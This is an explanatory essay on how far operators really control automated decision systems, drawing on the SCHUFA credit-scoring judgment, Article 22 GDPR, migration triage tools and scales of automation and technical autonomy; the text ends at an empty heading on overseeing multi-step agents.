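# Human control over automated decision systems: how system autonomy, fixed inputs and dispersed data sources reduce it

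## What it means for a person to control an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or places, or helps a person make one. Police forces use such systems to forecast burglaries, employers use them to score job applicants, and welfare agencies use them to flag benefit claims for investigation. When the output goes to a person who formally decides, the software is a decision-support system. The operator is the person who receives the output and can act on it, change it or reject it. When critics raise the risk of error or discrimination, organisations that use this software commonly reply that the operator stays in control.

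Control over an automated decision is the operator's ability to understand the system's output, to change or reject it for good reasons, and to answer for the result. The operator's signature on a form does not establish that they can do any of these things.

### One decision, from data to action

A single output can depend on many people, as hiring shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, gives the example of an employer whose applicants film themselves answering interview questions. One software module transcribes the speech. A second module, which developers trained on the answers of 1,000 earlier applicants, produces a suitability score between 0 and 100 per cent. A hiring manager receives the score but may ignore it when deciding whom to invite to an in-person interview.

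The system is known to make transcription errors when the sound is poor. These errors are worse for applicants whose first language is not English, and they can lower an applicant's score.

The hiring manager operates the system and the applicants supply the data, but developers decide how the system turns that data into a result. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) sets out their choices in order. Developers select the data sources, then the period and regions to include, then the unusual cases to discard. They may merge occupations into broader categories to make processing easier. They then choose the algorithm, its settings and how the screen presents the result. Analysts often leave these choices unstated, although they can change the answer. Meyer cites an exercise in which 29 research groups used the same data to test whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin.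 About two-thirds found a significant effect and the rest did not. Those were academic analyses, not working decision systems, but developers have the same freedom, and the hiring manager sees only the final number.

Other staff influence the decision without handling the individual case. The manager reports to a group leader and has to finish the task quickly, and the human resources department defines the procedure. A technician monitors the system's overall performance, and compliance officers judge complaints about fairness. The applicant, who is affected by the decision, has no part in this supervision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) objects that research on human control concentrates on the professional who uses the system and tends to overlook whether the affected person can understand and question the decision.

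### In, on and over the loop

The operator is usually called the "human in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase combines three traditions. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents accidental harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises serious actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. Because these roles differ, an outsider can learn little from the phrase alone about what the operator does.

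Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role rather than by spatial position. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the system produces decisions by default and the person can stop or alter them. The hiring manager is a gate, because no invitation goes out until the manager acts. If the software sent the invitations itself and gave the manager an hour to cancel them, the manager would be a switch. Scales that rank systems by level of automation place these two arrangements side by side, as if they differed only slightly in how automated they are.

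A person over the loop sets goals and limits for the system and reviews its results as a whole. A human resources department would hold this position if it set the minimum score and checked the outcomes every quarter. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider this kind of oversight necessary for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, while checking only the overall pattern can leave harm undetected until after it has happened. The terms are not settled, and Baum and Laux treat setting limits in advance as one form of being on the loop.

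*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that each position fails in its own way. People who must approve every case start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises, people who monitor lose attention, and people who review totals find out late that an individual has been harmed. The book recommends combining the positions according to what is at stake, with a person approving each case when the value is high or the people affected are vulnerable.

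Baum and Laux point out that a person at the gate who clicks "approve" on every case is necessary to the process but does not oversee it, since oversight takes preparation and a real capacity to intervene. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems. The metaphor came from remotely operated machines, where sensors sent signals to a controller and the controller sent commands back to the machine. Software that scores people has no such return path, because its information comes from many sources and the decision does not normally travel back to them. They use "humanwashing" to mean using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system look safe. They would ask anyone who claims there is a human in the loop what effect the person has on the decision, and what evidence shows it. The gate and the switch are still valid descriptions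 of where a person stands in the process, though neither specifies what the person can do there.

### The parts of control

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. This means the operator must understand the output, be able to change it, and have the time and will to do so.

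To understand the system, the operator needs to know only roughly what it is doing, what could go wrong and which interventions would help. Meyer adds that the operator also needs information besides the system's output, a condition organisations easily overlook. For example, a bank employee who sees only a credit recommendation has no other information about the applicant to weigh it against.

To control an automated decision, a person must have real power to intervene in it. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely disregards the reviewer's interventions.

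Time and willingness are harder for an outsider to observe. A job can be so uneventful that an ordinary person cannot keep paying attention, and Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Meyer describes how an operator can be blamed for either overriding or following the system. An operator who wrongly overrides a usually reliable system has caused a failure that the software would have avoided, while one who follows a bad output has failed to catch it.

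Answerability depends on the other parts. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, knowledge and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, which implies that an organisation cannot make someone responsible just by naming them. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone oversight experiment that fits this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those who had one. This finding is about how participants perceived their role, and is weaker evidence of how well they performed it.

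### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have considered control across the whole arrangement of people and machines, not only by the operator. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it was used to demand that humans remain in charge of the use of force. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines the term with two necessary conditions.

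The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the right way. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A hiring score that falls because of a bad microphone fails in the same way, since it varies with sound quality when the employer is using it to judge suitability for the job.

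The reasons may belong to the operator, designers or legislators, and may be near to the action or distant from it. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That same person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold him or her responsible. The idea extends a familiar judgement about drunk drivers, who may be unable to control the car when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink beforehand.

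Tracing fails when different people hold the two kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a responsibility gap that arises when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap could arise in the hiring case if the developers knew about the transcription errors but the manager who signs the rejections did not.

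Neither condition guarantees a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable. The account also leaves open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough.

### Oversight as a reduction in harm

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is to take over when the system fails. A more demanding way is to detect and correct wrong outputs, and the most demanding is for the person and system together to do better than either would alone.

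In the hiring example, oversight is divided among layers. The manager has a warning tool that shows audio quality and the rate of transcription errors, and can set a doubtful score aside. The technician looks for shifts in the ratings of different groups, and the compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the scoring module. Writing down this division exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

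This definition has the clear advantage that a reviewer's mere presence does not count as control, but it is difficult to apply. An employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it cannot easily count the errors that a reviewer prevented. Gaube and colleagues tested whether their documentation template was workable in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not whether it reduced harm. Tracing is also still necessary, because a lower rate of harm does not show who can answer for the harm that remains.

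### Authority without control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which an operator has little beyond the formal power to decide and serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process.

One of Wagner's cases is the border search, in which software combines airline passenger records with other data, including social media data bought from private companies, to estimate the probability that a traveller belongs to a criminal group. A police officer then decides whether to search the traveller. The officer can disregard the software in theory, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely in practice, partly because police forces use the searches to check and adjust the system, so even a fruitless search has a purpose. Some officers can help refine the algorithm later, but too late to affect the current traveller. The officer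 is nevertheless personally liable for mistakes, while Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable.

His evidence on the officers' behaviour is thin. It consists of conversations with people who know the field and a figure from the EU border agency Frontex that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure is for ordinary border checks, not the review of software alerts. But the argument does not depend on the exact number, because an officer who cannot realistically decline a search does not control the decision to make it, regardless of the rules.

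Wagner offers seven signs for recognising such cases. Four concern what the operator has: time, qualifications, support and access to information. The fifth is whether the system serves the operator or the operator must adapt to it. The sixth is agency, meaning that the operator has the authority to change decisions and regularly uses it. The seventh, liability, is counterintuitive, because the more legal blame the operator would carry for a failure, the more reason there is to suspect that the organisation put the operator there to take the blame.

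### What separates the operator from the outcome

Operators lose control partly because of poor working conditions, and partly because the system's design and the origin of its data determine how far they are from whatever produces the output. This separation, called the operator's distance, increases when the system is more autonomous, its inputs are fixed or its data comes from dispersed sources.

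Technical autonomy is how independently the system reaches its output. It is high when the system's workings are opaque, its results are hard to predict, and it learns and takes in new data. An email spam filter is a mild example. It learns from messages that people mark as junk, so its sorting changes over time. A user who finds a job offer in the junk folder can move it back but usually cannot tell why it went there.

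Fixed inputs are data entered in preset fields or categories that the operator cannot add to for a particular case. For example, an online insurance form may accept only one occupation. If an applicant works as a carpenter in summer and a ski instructor in winter, whoever handles the application sees only one of those jobs.

Data sources are dispersed when the data is recorded by many people or organizations, most of them unknown to the operator. A credit report, for example, may combine entries from several banks and a telephone company. A loan officer who sees a missed payment on the report generally has no way to ask the person who recorded it whether it was a mistake.

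An assessment of human control has to consider these factors together with what the operator actually does. It has to establish where the decision happens first, because nobody can measure the operator's influence on the decision without knowing that.

1. Locate the decision: find the point at which the outcome is fixed in practice, and who acts there.
2. Grade the system by its level of automation and its technical autonomy.
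3. Examine the inputs and data sources for what the categories leave out and for who recorded the entries.
4. Measure the operator's influence, including overrides, which are decisions that depart from the system's output.
5. Test error detection, because automation bias, the tendency to follow an output without enough checking, can leave a well-placed operator ineffective.
6. Compare the findings with the law, which uses the standard of meaningful human involvement to separate real participation in a decision from a formality.

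## Finding the point at which the decision is made

An assessment of human control starts with a list of every point at which a system's output determines what happens to someone. The final signature is one such point, but an earlier output may already have fixed the result. To find these points, an assessor can follow a single case from the arrival of the data to the moment the person is affected, and note at each output what would happen if nobody intervened. An output determines the result if no person sees the case afterwards, or if the people who see it almost always accept the output.

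Those affected can rarely draw up this list themselves. According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, they often see only the end of the process, such as a letter announcing an investigation into their marriage. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, investigated the tool behind such letters and found that getting information about it can take years. Nobody told the charity when or why the tool's criteria had changed. The list therefore has to come from the organisation's own records and be checked again after every software update.

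### Decisions made in stages

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) studied this problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It is easiest to apply to a process with one step, but many processes combine several manual and automated steps. A visa office, for example, might score applications for risk, send them to different teams according to the score, and only then have an officer decide. It is hard to say which of these stages is the decision, a problem Binns and Veale call "locating decisions".

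The article describes five complications. A process can have adequate human input overall and still leave some people with none, for example if staff read every application except those with the lowest scores. The law does not specify which stage counts as the decision. It is also unclear whether a decision's significance depends on what it could do to anyone or on what it does to a particular person. This matters for a fraud check that could block any payment but lets most through. An early automated step can rule out results that a later reviewer might have chosen, as when a recruiter picks from a shortlist that software has drawn up. Finally, attention to the last step can reduce scrutiny of earlier ones. Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, thought this last complication perhaps the most significant, because earlier outputs determine the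 options that the final decision-maker sees.

Automated routing can matter even when a person decides every case. Binns (2019), in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a guide for lawyers, points out that an automated first stage may determine which official assesses a case, and so the type and quality of judgement it receives. If software sends one applicant's file to a hurried junior officer and another's to a specialist, a person decides both cases, but the software has determined which file gets the closer reading.

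### A screening example

Suppose an agency runs 50,000 benefit claims through software that looks for fraud. The software flags 1,000 claims and the agency pays the rest. Staff examine the flagged claims, clear 400 and act on the other 600. Staff have reviewed 2 per cent of the claims, and the software alone has settled the rest.

| Group | Files | Who settled the outcome | Who is harmed by an error |
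|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 49,000 | The software alone | The public, which pays fraudulent claims that nobody examines |
| Flagged, then cleared | 400 | Staff | Honest claimants, through delay and questioning; the public, if staff cleared a fraudulent claim |
| Flagged and not cleared | 600 | Staff, starting from the flag | Honest claimants who lose money or come under investigation |

Staff changed the result in 0.8 per cent of all cases. The agency could also truthfully report that they rejected 40 per cent of the flags, which would suggest firmer control. Neither figure measures errors among the 49,000 claims that no one opened. If the software wrongly passed 1 per cent of those claims, reviewers would not come across any of the 490 errors in the normal course of work.

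Who is harmed depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the same software selected jobseekers for extra training, the 49,000 would include people who needed the training and never got it. They would receive no letter and have no refusal to appeal against. An agency that checked only flagged files would miss them, because it would be checking only people it had already chosen to help.

Some immigration systems automate only the favourable result. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa. The software compares each application with several databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds no match, it issues the authorisation; otherwise, a national office processes the application by hand. Norway's immigration directorate automates approvals of family immigration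 and citizenship applications and leaves the others to caseworkers. This protects applicants from a refusal that no person has considered, although a mistaken match still delays them. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 covers the automatic approvals too. Article 22 applies to legal effects of any kind, whereas the parallel EU directive on police data mentions "adverse" legal effects.

### When a score is the decision

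In the screening example, one agency runs every stage, but credit scoring divides the stages between companies, and each can say that the other decides. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in case C-634/21, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to the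 administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It regarded the score as solely automated because it came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The score also affected the outcome for applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Because the court treated the score as the decision, it did not matter that someone at the bank acted afterwards.

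The CJEU also considered what would follow if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to OQ, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because it generally does not have the information. Splitting the process between two companies would leave her without the protection that the law provides when one company does everything.

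The ruling did not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows exceptions. According to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Wiesbaden court still had to assess whether German law contained a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of a score but not its creation.

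### How far the judgment reaches

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued for a similar reading before the judgment. They considered the objection that it makes the word "solely" pointless, since the law would then apply to processes in which a person takes part. They replied that the final human decision stays outside Article 22, while an automated output that comes before it can be a decision of its own. They would ask how much that output affects the person concerned, not whether the later human review was meaningful. This does not entirely avoid the difficulty. In their own example, a tool finds similar past cases for an official who is deciding on a benefit, and nobody can tell how much the search results affected the claimant without knowing what the official did with them.

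Some guidance still treats scoring as a step before the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, divides the process into processing personal data, profiling and decision-making. These stages are useful headings for the assessor's list, but the SCHUFA facts show why the assessor must also check how often the decision departs from the profiling result.

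The main uncertainty is how strongly someone must rely on an output before it becomes the decision. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads the SCHUFA judgment as covering any automated assessment that significantly shapes a later outcome. However, the judgment rested on stronger evidence of reliance, since the bank refused people with low scores almost automatically. Palmiotto expects the court's "determining role" test to be harder to apply in other cases, because the evidence in SCHUFA showed so clearly that the bank exercised no discretion. An official who follows a risk score in 70 per cent of cases might be deferring to it or agreeing with it on the merits, and the judgment sets no percentage.

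The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet* (C-203/22). As Mike reports, it held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of the logic behind an automated decision about them. A company cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, and a court or supervisory authority has to balance the interests. This gives people in OQ's position a way to find out what happened when the score was produced.

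Mike would extend the reasoning to series of small outputs that add up. He distinguishes an output that only fails to select someone once from one that changes the person's standing in the system. In 2021 an Amsterdam court found that Uber's automated allocation of rides did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but that automated fines by its competitor Ola did. A driver who misses one ride can get the next on the same terms, while a fine alters the driver's contractual position. The Italian data protection authority applied Article 22 to the food delivery company Deliveroo, whose software ranked riders for access to the busiest shifts, although no single shift was decisive. Most of the national decisions Mike discusses, including these, came before SCHUFA, so they are better evidence of where the reasoning could lead than of how courts have applied it.

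### Triage, suspicion and evidence

Most of the migration and asylum systems that Palmiotto examined do not issue decisions. She therefore classifies them by what their output does in the wider process, as automated triage, automated suspicion or automated evidence.

Automated triage sorts cases and assigns them to staff. After Brexit, the UK received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay. Software assigned these to caseworkers by skills and experience, giving the more complex cases to more senior officers. The European Commission regards such tools as low-risk, reasoning that an official who receives an unsuitable case will pass it on. This view is plausible when the sorting affects only workload, but less so for the tool that the UK Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Applicants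 at higher risk levels received more scrutiny. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, but withdrew it before the hearing. Palmiotto reports that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The full details of the algorithm remain unknown, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the sorting caused.

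Automated suspicion marks a person for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used software to look for sham marriages by sorting engaged couples into green and red categories. A red result could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days. Officials called this triage too, and Palmiotto thinks the word diverts attention from the tool's purpose. An official formally decides whether to investigate, and Palmiotto concludes that the flag is not a decision under Article 22. But the harm to the couple begins with the investigation, even if the official eventually clears them.

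The Dutch litigation over SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on possible welfare fraud, raised the same issue. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that submitting a risk report affected the person significantly but had no legal effect. It did not rule on whether the report was an automated decision, because it was reviewing the legislation under the right to private life. Palmiotto notes a similar approach in the CJEU's rulings on the automated screening of air passengers and of telephone and internet data. The CJEU did not classify the systems as fully or partly automated. It required a person to re-examine each positive result before the authorities took any measure against the individual, and required states to provide the staff and materials for this.

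Automated evidence supplies a fact on which a human decision depends. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters, received refugee status in Canada after saying they had fled Somalia. Two years later the authorities revoked it after concluding that the sisters were Kenyans who had entered on study permits under other names. The main evidence was a photo comparison made with facial recognition software. People made the decision, but if they accepted the match, they had little left to decide. In the UK, the Home Office relied on voice recognition software to accuse tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test. It cancelled visas and detained and deported some of the students. Audits and experts later found the software full of errors. Palmiotto calls such outputs evidence so that the person affected can invoke the rules on admissibility and the right to see and challenge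 the material.

### Caseworkers and the officials above them

A list of decision points must also include choices that apply to everyone. In the screening example, someone set the threshold that produced 1,000 flags. A lower threshold would have caught more fraud but also troubled a larger number of honest claimants. The staff who review the flagged files cannot change this balance, because they never see the claims below the threshold.

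*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the practical decision-maker, who decides single cases, from the strategic decision-maker, who sets goals and selects the algorithm. In its example, a public employment service uses software to predict each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommend a measure such as a training course. A caseworker accepts or changes the recommendation. Senior officials or politicians have already set the system's goals, perhaps reducing unemployment and treating different groups equally.

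These goals can conflict, and a caseworker who sees only local cases cannot settle the conflict. Suppose two towns have 100 jobseekers each. The first has 80 men and 20 women and receives 50 training places. The second has 20 men and 80 women and receives 10. Each caseworker gives men and women the same chance within the town, yet across both towns 42 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women get a place. Neither caseworker has done anything wrong, but correcting the result would take more places or a different rule, and their superiors control both.

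Tschiatschek and colleagues also simulated the problem, using 506 records from an old dataset on Boston housing and classifiers as caseworkers. When the simulated caseworkers pursued the official's goals separately in two subpopulations, they did better on one fairness measure and worse on another than a single policy applied to everyone. The differences were small relative to the margins of error, and accuracy was close to that of guessing. The arithmetic therefore supports coordination more strongly than this experiment does.

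Their other simulations suggest that caseworkers are not entirely powerless. Very different weightings of two fairness goals led to decisions that differed in no more than 1 per cent of cases. A caseworker who changes only a few recommendations, whether out of prejudice or better knowledge of the person, may therefore be serving goals that the official did not choose. A single caseworker can disrupt a policy in this way but cannot correct it.

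An official who sets a system's rules does not thereby decide individual cases. When the Italian authority investigated the delivery company Foodinho in 2021, it rejected the argument that because employees had configured the system's settings by hand, the system was not automated. The software then applied those settings to each rider without anyone looking at the case. An assessor should therefore record the threshold as a separate entry, name the official who can change it, and not count that official as a reviewer of the files it sorts.

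## Grading how independently the system works

Every decision point on the assessor's list needs two grades, one for level of automation and one for technical autonomy. The level of automation describes how the organisation divides the task between the software and the operator, from software that suggests options to software that acts without telling anyone. A system can be high on one grade and low on the other, although people often treat them as the same thing. For example, a timer that switches off street lamps at dawn has a high level of automation because it acts without asking anyone, but it has little technical autonomy because anyone who knows the setting can predict what it will do.

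### How scales of automation developed

Scales of automation originated in work on remotely controlled machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes as the computer does more. Their scale of automation has ten levels.

Endsley's 1987 scale, for expert systems in aircraft cockpits, has four levels: the system recommends options, acts if the operator agrees, acts unless the operator vetoes, or acts alone. In the same year Wiener proposed a scale with two dimensions, how much the computer monitors and how much it controls. MITRE, an American research organisation, explains in its account of aviation automation that the manual end of Wiener's scale brings a heavy workload and fatigue, while the automatic end brings boredom, complacency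 and loss of skill.

Giving a whole task a single level of autonomy can hide large differences between its parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each to a different degree. In a benefits agency, software might collect a claimant's records and calculate a risk score without help, but leave an official to choose what to do. If the official chooses to stop the payment, the software might then do so automatically.

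*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that suggests it matters which stage of a task is automated. Thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. They benefited most when the system carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

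These results come from simulator work, which differs from judging a benefit claim. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. A level of automation therefore does not predict how well an operator will perform, and is best used to record how work is divided between the operator and the system.

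### Two scales in one taxonomy

*A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) uses separate scales for automation and technical autonomy. It is intended for managers, lawyers and others without technical training. Its literature review found two lines of research, one on who does which part of a task and the other on how much freedom the technology has in doing its part. The paper illustrates the difference with self-driving cars. All of them are fully automated because no one drives them, but one may always respond to the same information in the same way, while another learns and exchanges data with other systems.

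The taxonomy's automation scale takes Endsley's four levels and adds a fifth, in which the system acts and then informs the operator. It has no level for purely manual work because the taxonomy covers only tasks that people and machines share. The table applies the scale to an agency that suspends benefit payments.

| Level of automation | How a suspension happens | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
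| 1. Offers options | The software lists possible responses to a doubtful claim, and the official picks one | Any option that the software left off the list |
| 2. Acts with approval | The software proposes a suspension and carries it out if the official agrees | The choice between options, because only one appears |
| 3. Acts unless the operator vetoes | The software suspends the payment after 24 hours unless the official objects | The protection of delay, because doing nothing lets the suspension go ahead |
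| 4. Acts, then informs | The software suspends the payment and notifies the official | The chance to prevent the suspension, which the official can now only reverse |
| 5. Acts without informing | The software suspends the payment and tells no official | The knowledge that there is anything to reverse |

The change from level 2 to level 3 matters more than the others for an overworked official. At level 2, claims that the official has no time to read wait in a queue while the payments continue. At level 3, suspensions in the same backlog take effect without review.

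For technical autonomy, Simmler and Frischknecht found no existing scale that suited their purpose, so they built one from four questions:

1. Can the user or an observer trace how the system gets from the input to the output? If not, the system is opaque.
2. Does the same input always lead to the same output? If not, the system is unpredictable.
3. Can the system learn from its experience?
4. Can the system widen its original input, by working with other systems or by gathering data itself? If so, the system is open.

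A "yes" to questions 1 and 2 points to low autonomy, and a "yes" to questions 3 and 4 to high autonomy. Each level adds one property to those below it. The examples in the table are from Simmler and Frischknecht, and the last column describes what each level means for the operator's control.

| Technical autonomy | Properties | Example | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the four | A simple calculator | Nothing, since the operator can follow and repeat every step |
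| 2 | Opaque | A system that weights several factors in a way the user cannot fully trace | The reason for the output |
| 3 | Opaque, unpredictable | A system with a deliberate element of chance | The ability to check an output by running the case again |
| 4 | Opaque, unpredictable, learns | A system that uses machine learning | Confidence that last month's experience of its errors still applies |
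| 5 | Opaque, unpredictable, learns, open | A machine-learning system that can find new data on the internet | Knowledge of which data the output depends on |

### Grading three systems

Suppose a benefits agency is choosing between three tools for finding doubtful claims. The cheapest is a points checklist. It gives a claim two points for a change of address in the past year, three for income that differs from the tax record, and four for a bank account that another claimant also uses. If a claim scores five points or more, the screen suggests an interview, a home visit or a letter, and the official decides.

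The official can add up the points by hand, so the checklist is not opaque. The same answers always give the same total. The point values do not change with experience, and the checklist cannot look anything up. Its technical autonomy and level of automation are both level 1. If a claimant scores five because she moved house and changed jobs, the official can see that the move contributed two points, decide that it was innocent, and treat the score as three. The official cannot add a missing question, but that is a limit of the checklist's fixed inputs and does not affect this grade.

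The next tool is a machine-learning model that combines 200 items of data into a score between 0 and 100. Developers trained it on 20,000 past investigations and then froze it. When the score is above 80, the software proposes a suspension and carries it out if the official agrees, which is level 2 on the automation scale.

The model is opaque because the official cannot trace how 200 items produced a score of 84. It gives the same claim the same score every time, does not learn and cannot find new data, so its technical autonomy is level 2. The official can still test it by changing the inputs. If the score drops from 84 to 60 when the official enters the claimant's old address, the claimant's move made a large difference in this case.

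An assessor who relied on the taxonomy's examples could grade this model too high. Simmler and Frischknecht give "a technical system drawing upon a machine learning algorithm" as an example of level 4, but their definition of that level requires a system that can learn, and a frozen model has stopped learning. The assessor should grade the model by the answers to the four questions, not by how it was built.

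The most elaborate tool is an agent built on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The official enters a claim number. The agent searches company registers and websites, chooses what to look up next, writes a report and keeps notes for later cases. It suspends the payment after 24 hours unless the official objects.

This agent is at level 3 on the automation scale and level 5 for technical autonomy. Its notes allow it to learn, and its searches make it open. The official cannot trace how the model reached its conclusion. A second run may produce a different report, because the model selects its words partly at random and the websites may have changed. Running the case again is no longer a useful check, because comparing two conflicting reports does not reveal which one is wrong. To dispute the result, the official has to find the pages the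 agent read and judge whether they are about the right person.

The agency could set the level of automation differently for each tool. The checklist has the lowest technical autonomy, but it would have the highest level of automation if it could suspend payments without telling anyone. If the agent could only suggest lines of inquiry, it would have the lowest level of automation despite having the highest technical autonomy.

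### Systems with no place on the scale

Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, and the autonomy scale covers five of them. Some of the missing combinations are easy to find in practice.

A system can learn and still be transparent. Suppose the software recalculates the checklist's point values each month from the results of past investigations and displays the new values. The official can still trace every total, and the same answers give the same total all month. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that once a system can learn, nobody can fully predict or trace it, because both the input and the route to the output may change. Their argument fits software that adjusts itself continually and keeps no record of the changes. It fits the monthly checklist less well, because the official loses only the assurance that a total will mean the same thing next month.

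The agent causes a more practical difficulty if the agency switches off its notes. It is then opaque, unpredictable and open, because it still chooses its own sources, but it does not learn. Level 3 is for closed systems and level 5 is for systems that learn, so the agent fits neither. A public lottery that selects one tax return in a hundred for inspection has no level either, because its selections are unpredictable but anyone can follow how it makes them.

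The yes-or-no answers also leave out differences of degree. A system that changes its answer once in 10,000 repeated cases and one that changes it once in three would both count as unpredictable. The taxonomy's question about traceability mentions "the user and/or observer", but an engineer at the supplier may be able to trace a score that the official cannot. The official cannot trace even a simple points total if the supplier keeps the points secret. When the purpose is to assess control, the answer should describe what the operator can trace.

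Simmler and Frischknecht accept that all four properties come in degrees. They defend yes-or-no answers as a simplification that makes the taxonomy practical, and argue that the number of levels affects only precision and ease of use. This defence is reasonable for a first classification by someone without technical training, but weaker when an agency wants to know whether a new version is better, because a large improvement can leave the level unchanged. The agency can add a measurement. For example, it can run 100 past cases twice, report that 12 per cent came out differently, and compare that figure with the next version's.

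That test depends on what counts as the same input. For the operator, the input is what they can see and set, which here is the claim number. If an official enters the same claim number twice, the agent may read different web pages and give a different result, which makes it unpredictable to the official. Someone could still argue that the web pages are part of the input and that the software itself is consistent.

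The most serious objection to the automation scale is that a low level of automation does not necessarily leave people with much control. Simmler and Frischknecht write that a higher level leaves people with less control over the system's actions, which is true of formal roles. But the bank in the SCHUFA case and Wagner's border officer both formally made the decision, which looks like level 1, while in practice the software's output largely settled the outcome.

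Simmler and Frischknecht have no direct answer to this. They designed the taxonomy to capture the basic structure of a collaboration and how society perceives it, and they leave the effect of the levels on people's decisions and trust to later research. They add that an assessor must consider separately whether the task is suitable for automation at all. These limits are fair for a taxonomy, but they matter when Simmler and Frischknecht suggest that organisations could sort their systems into low, medium and high, and apply less monitoring and fewer precautions to the low group. A simple score that officials always follow would then receive the least monitoring, although it determines the outcome of every case.

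### Overseeing agents that take many steps

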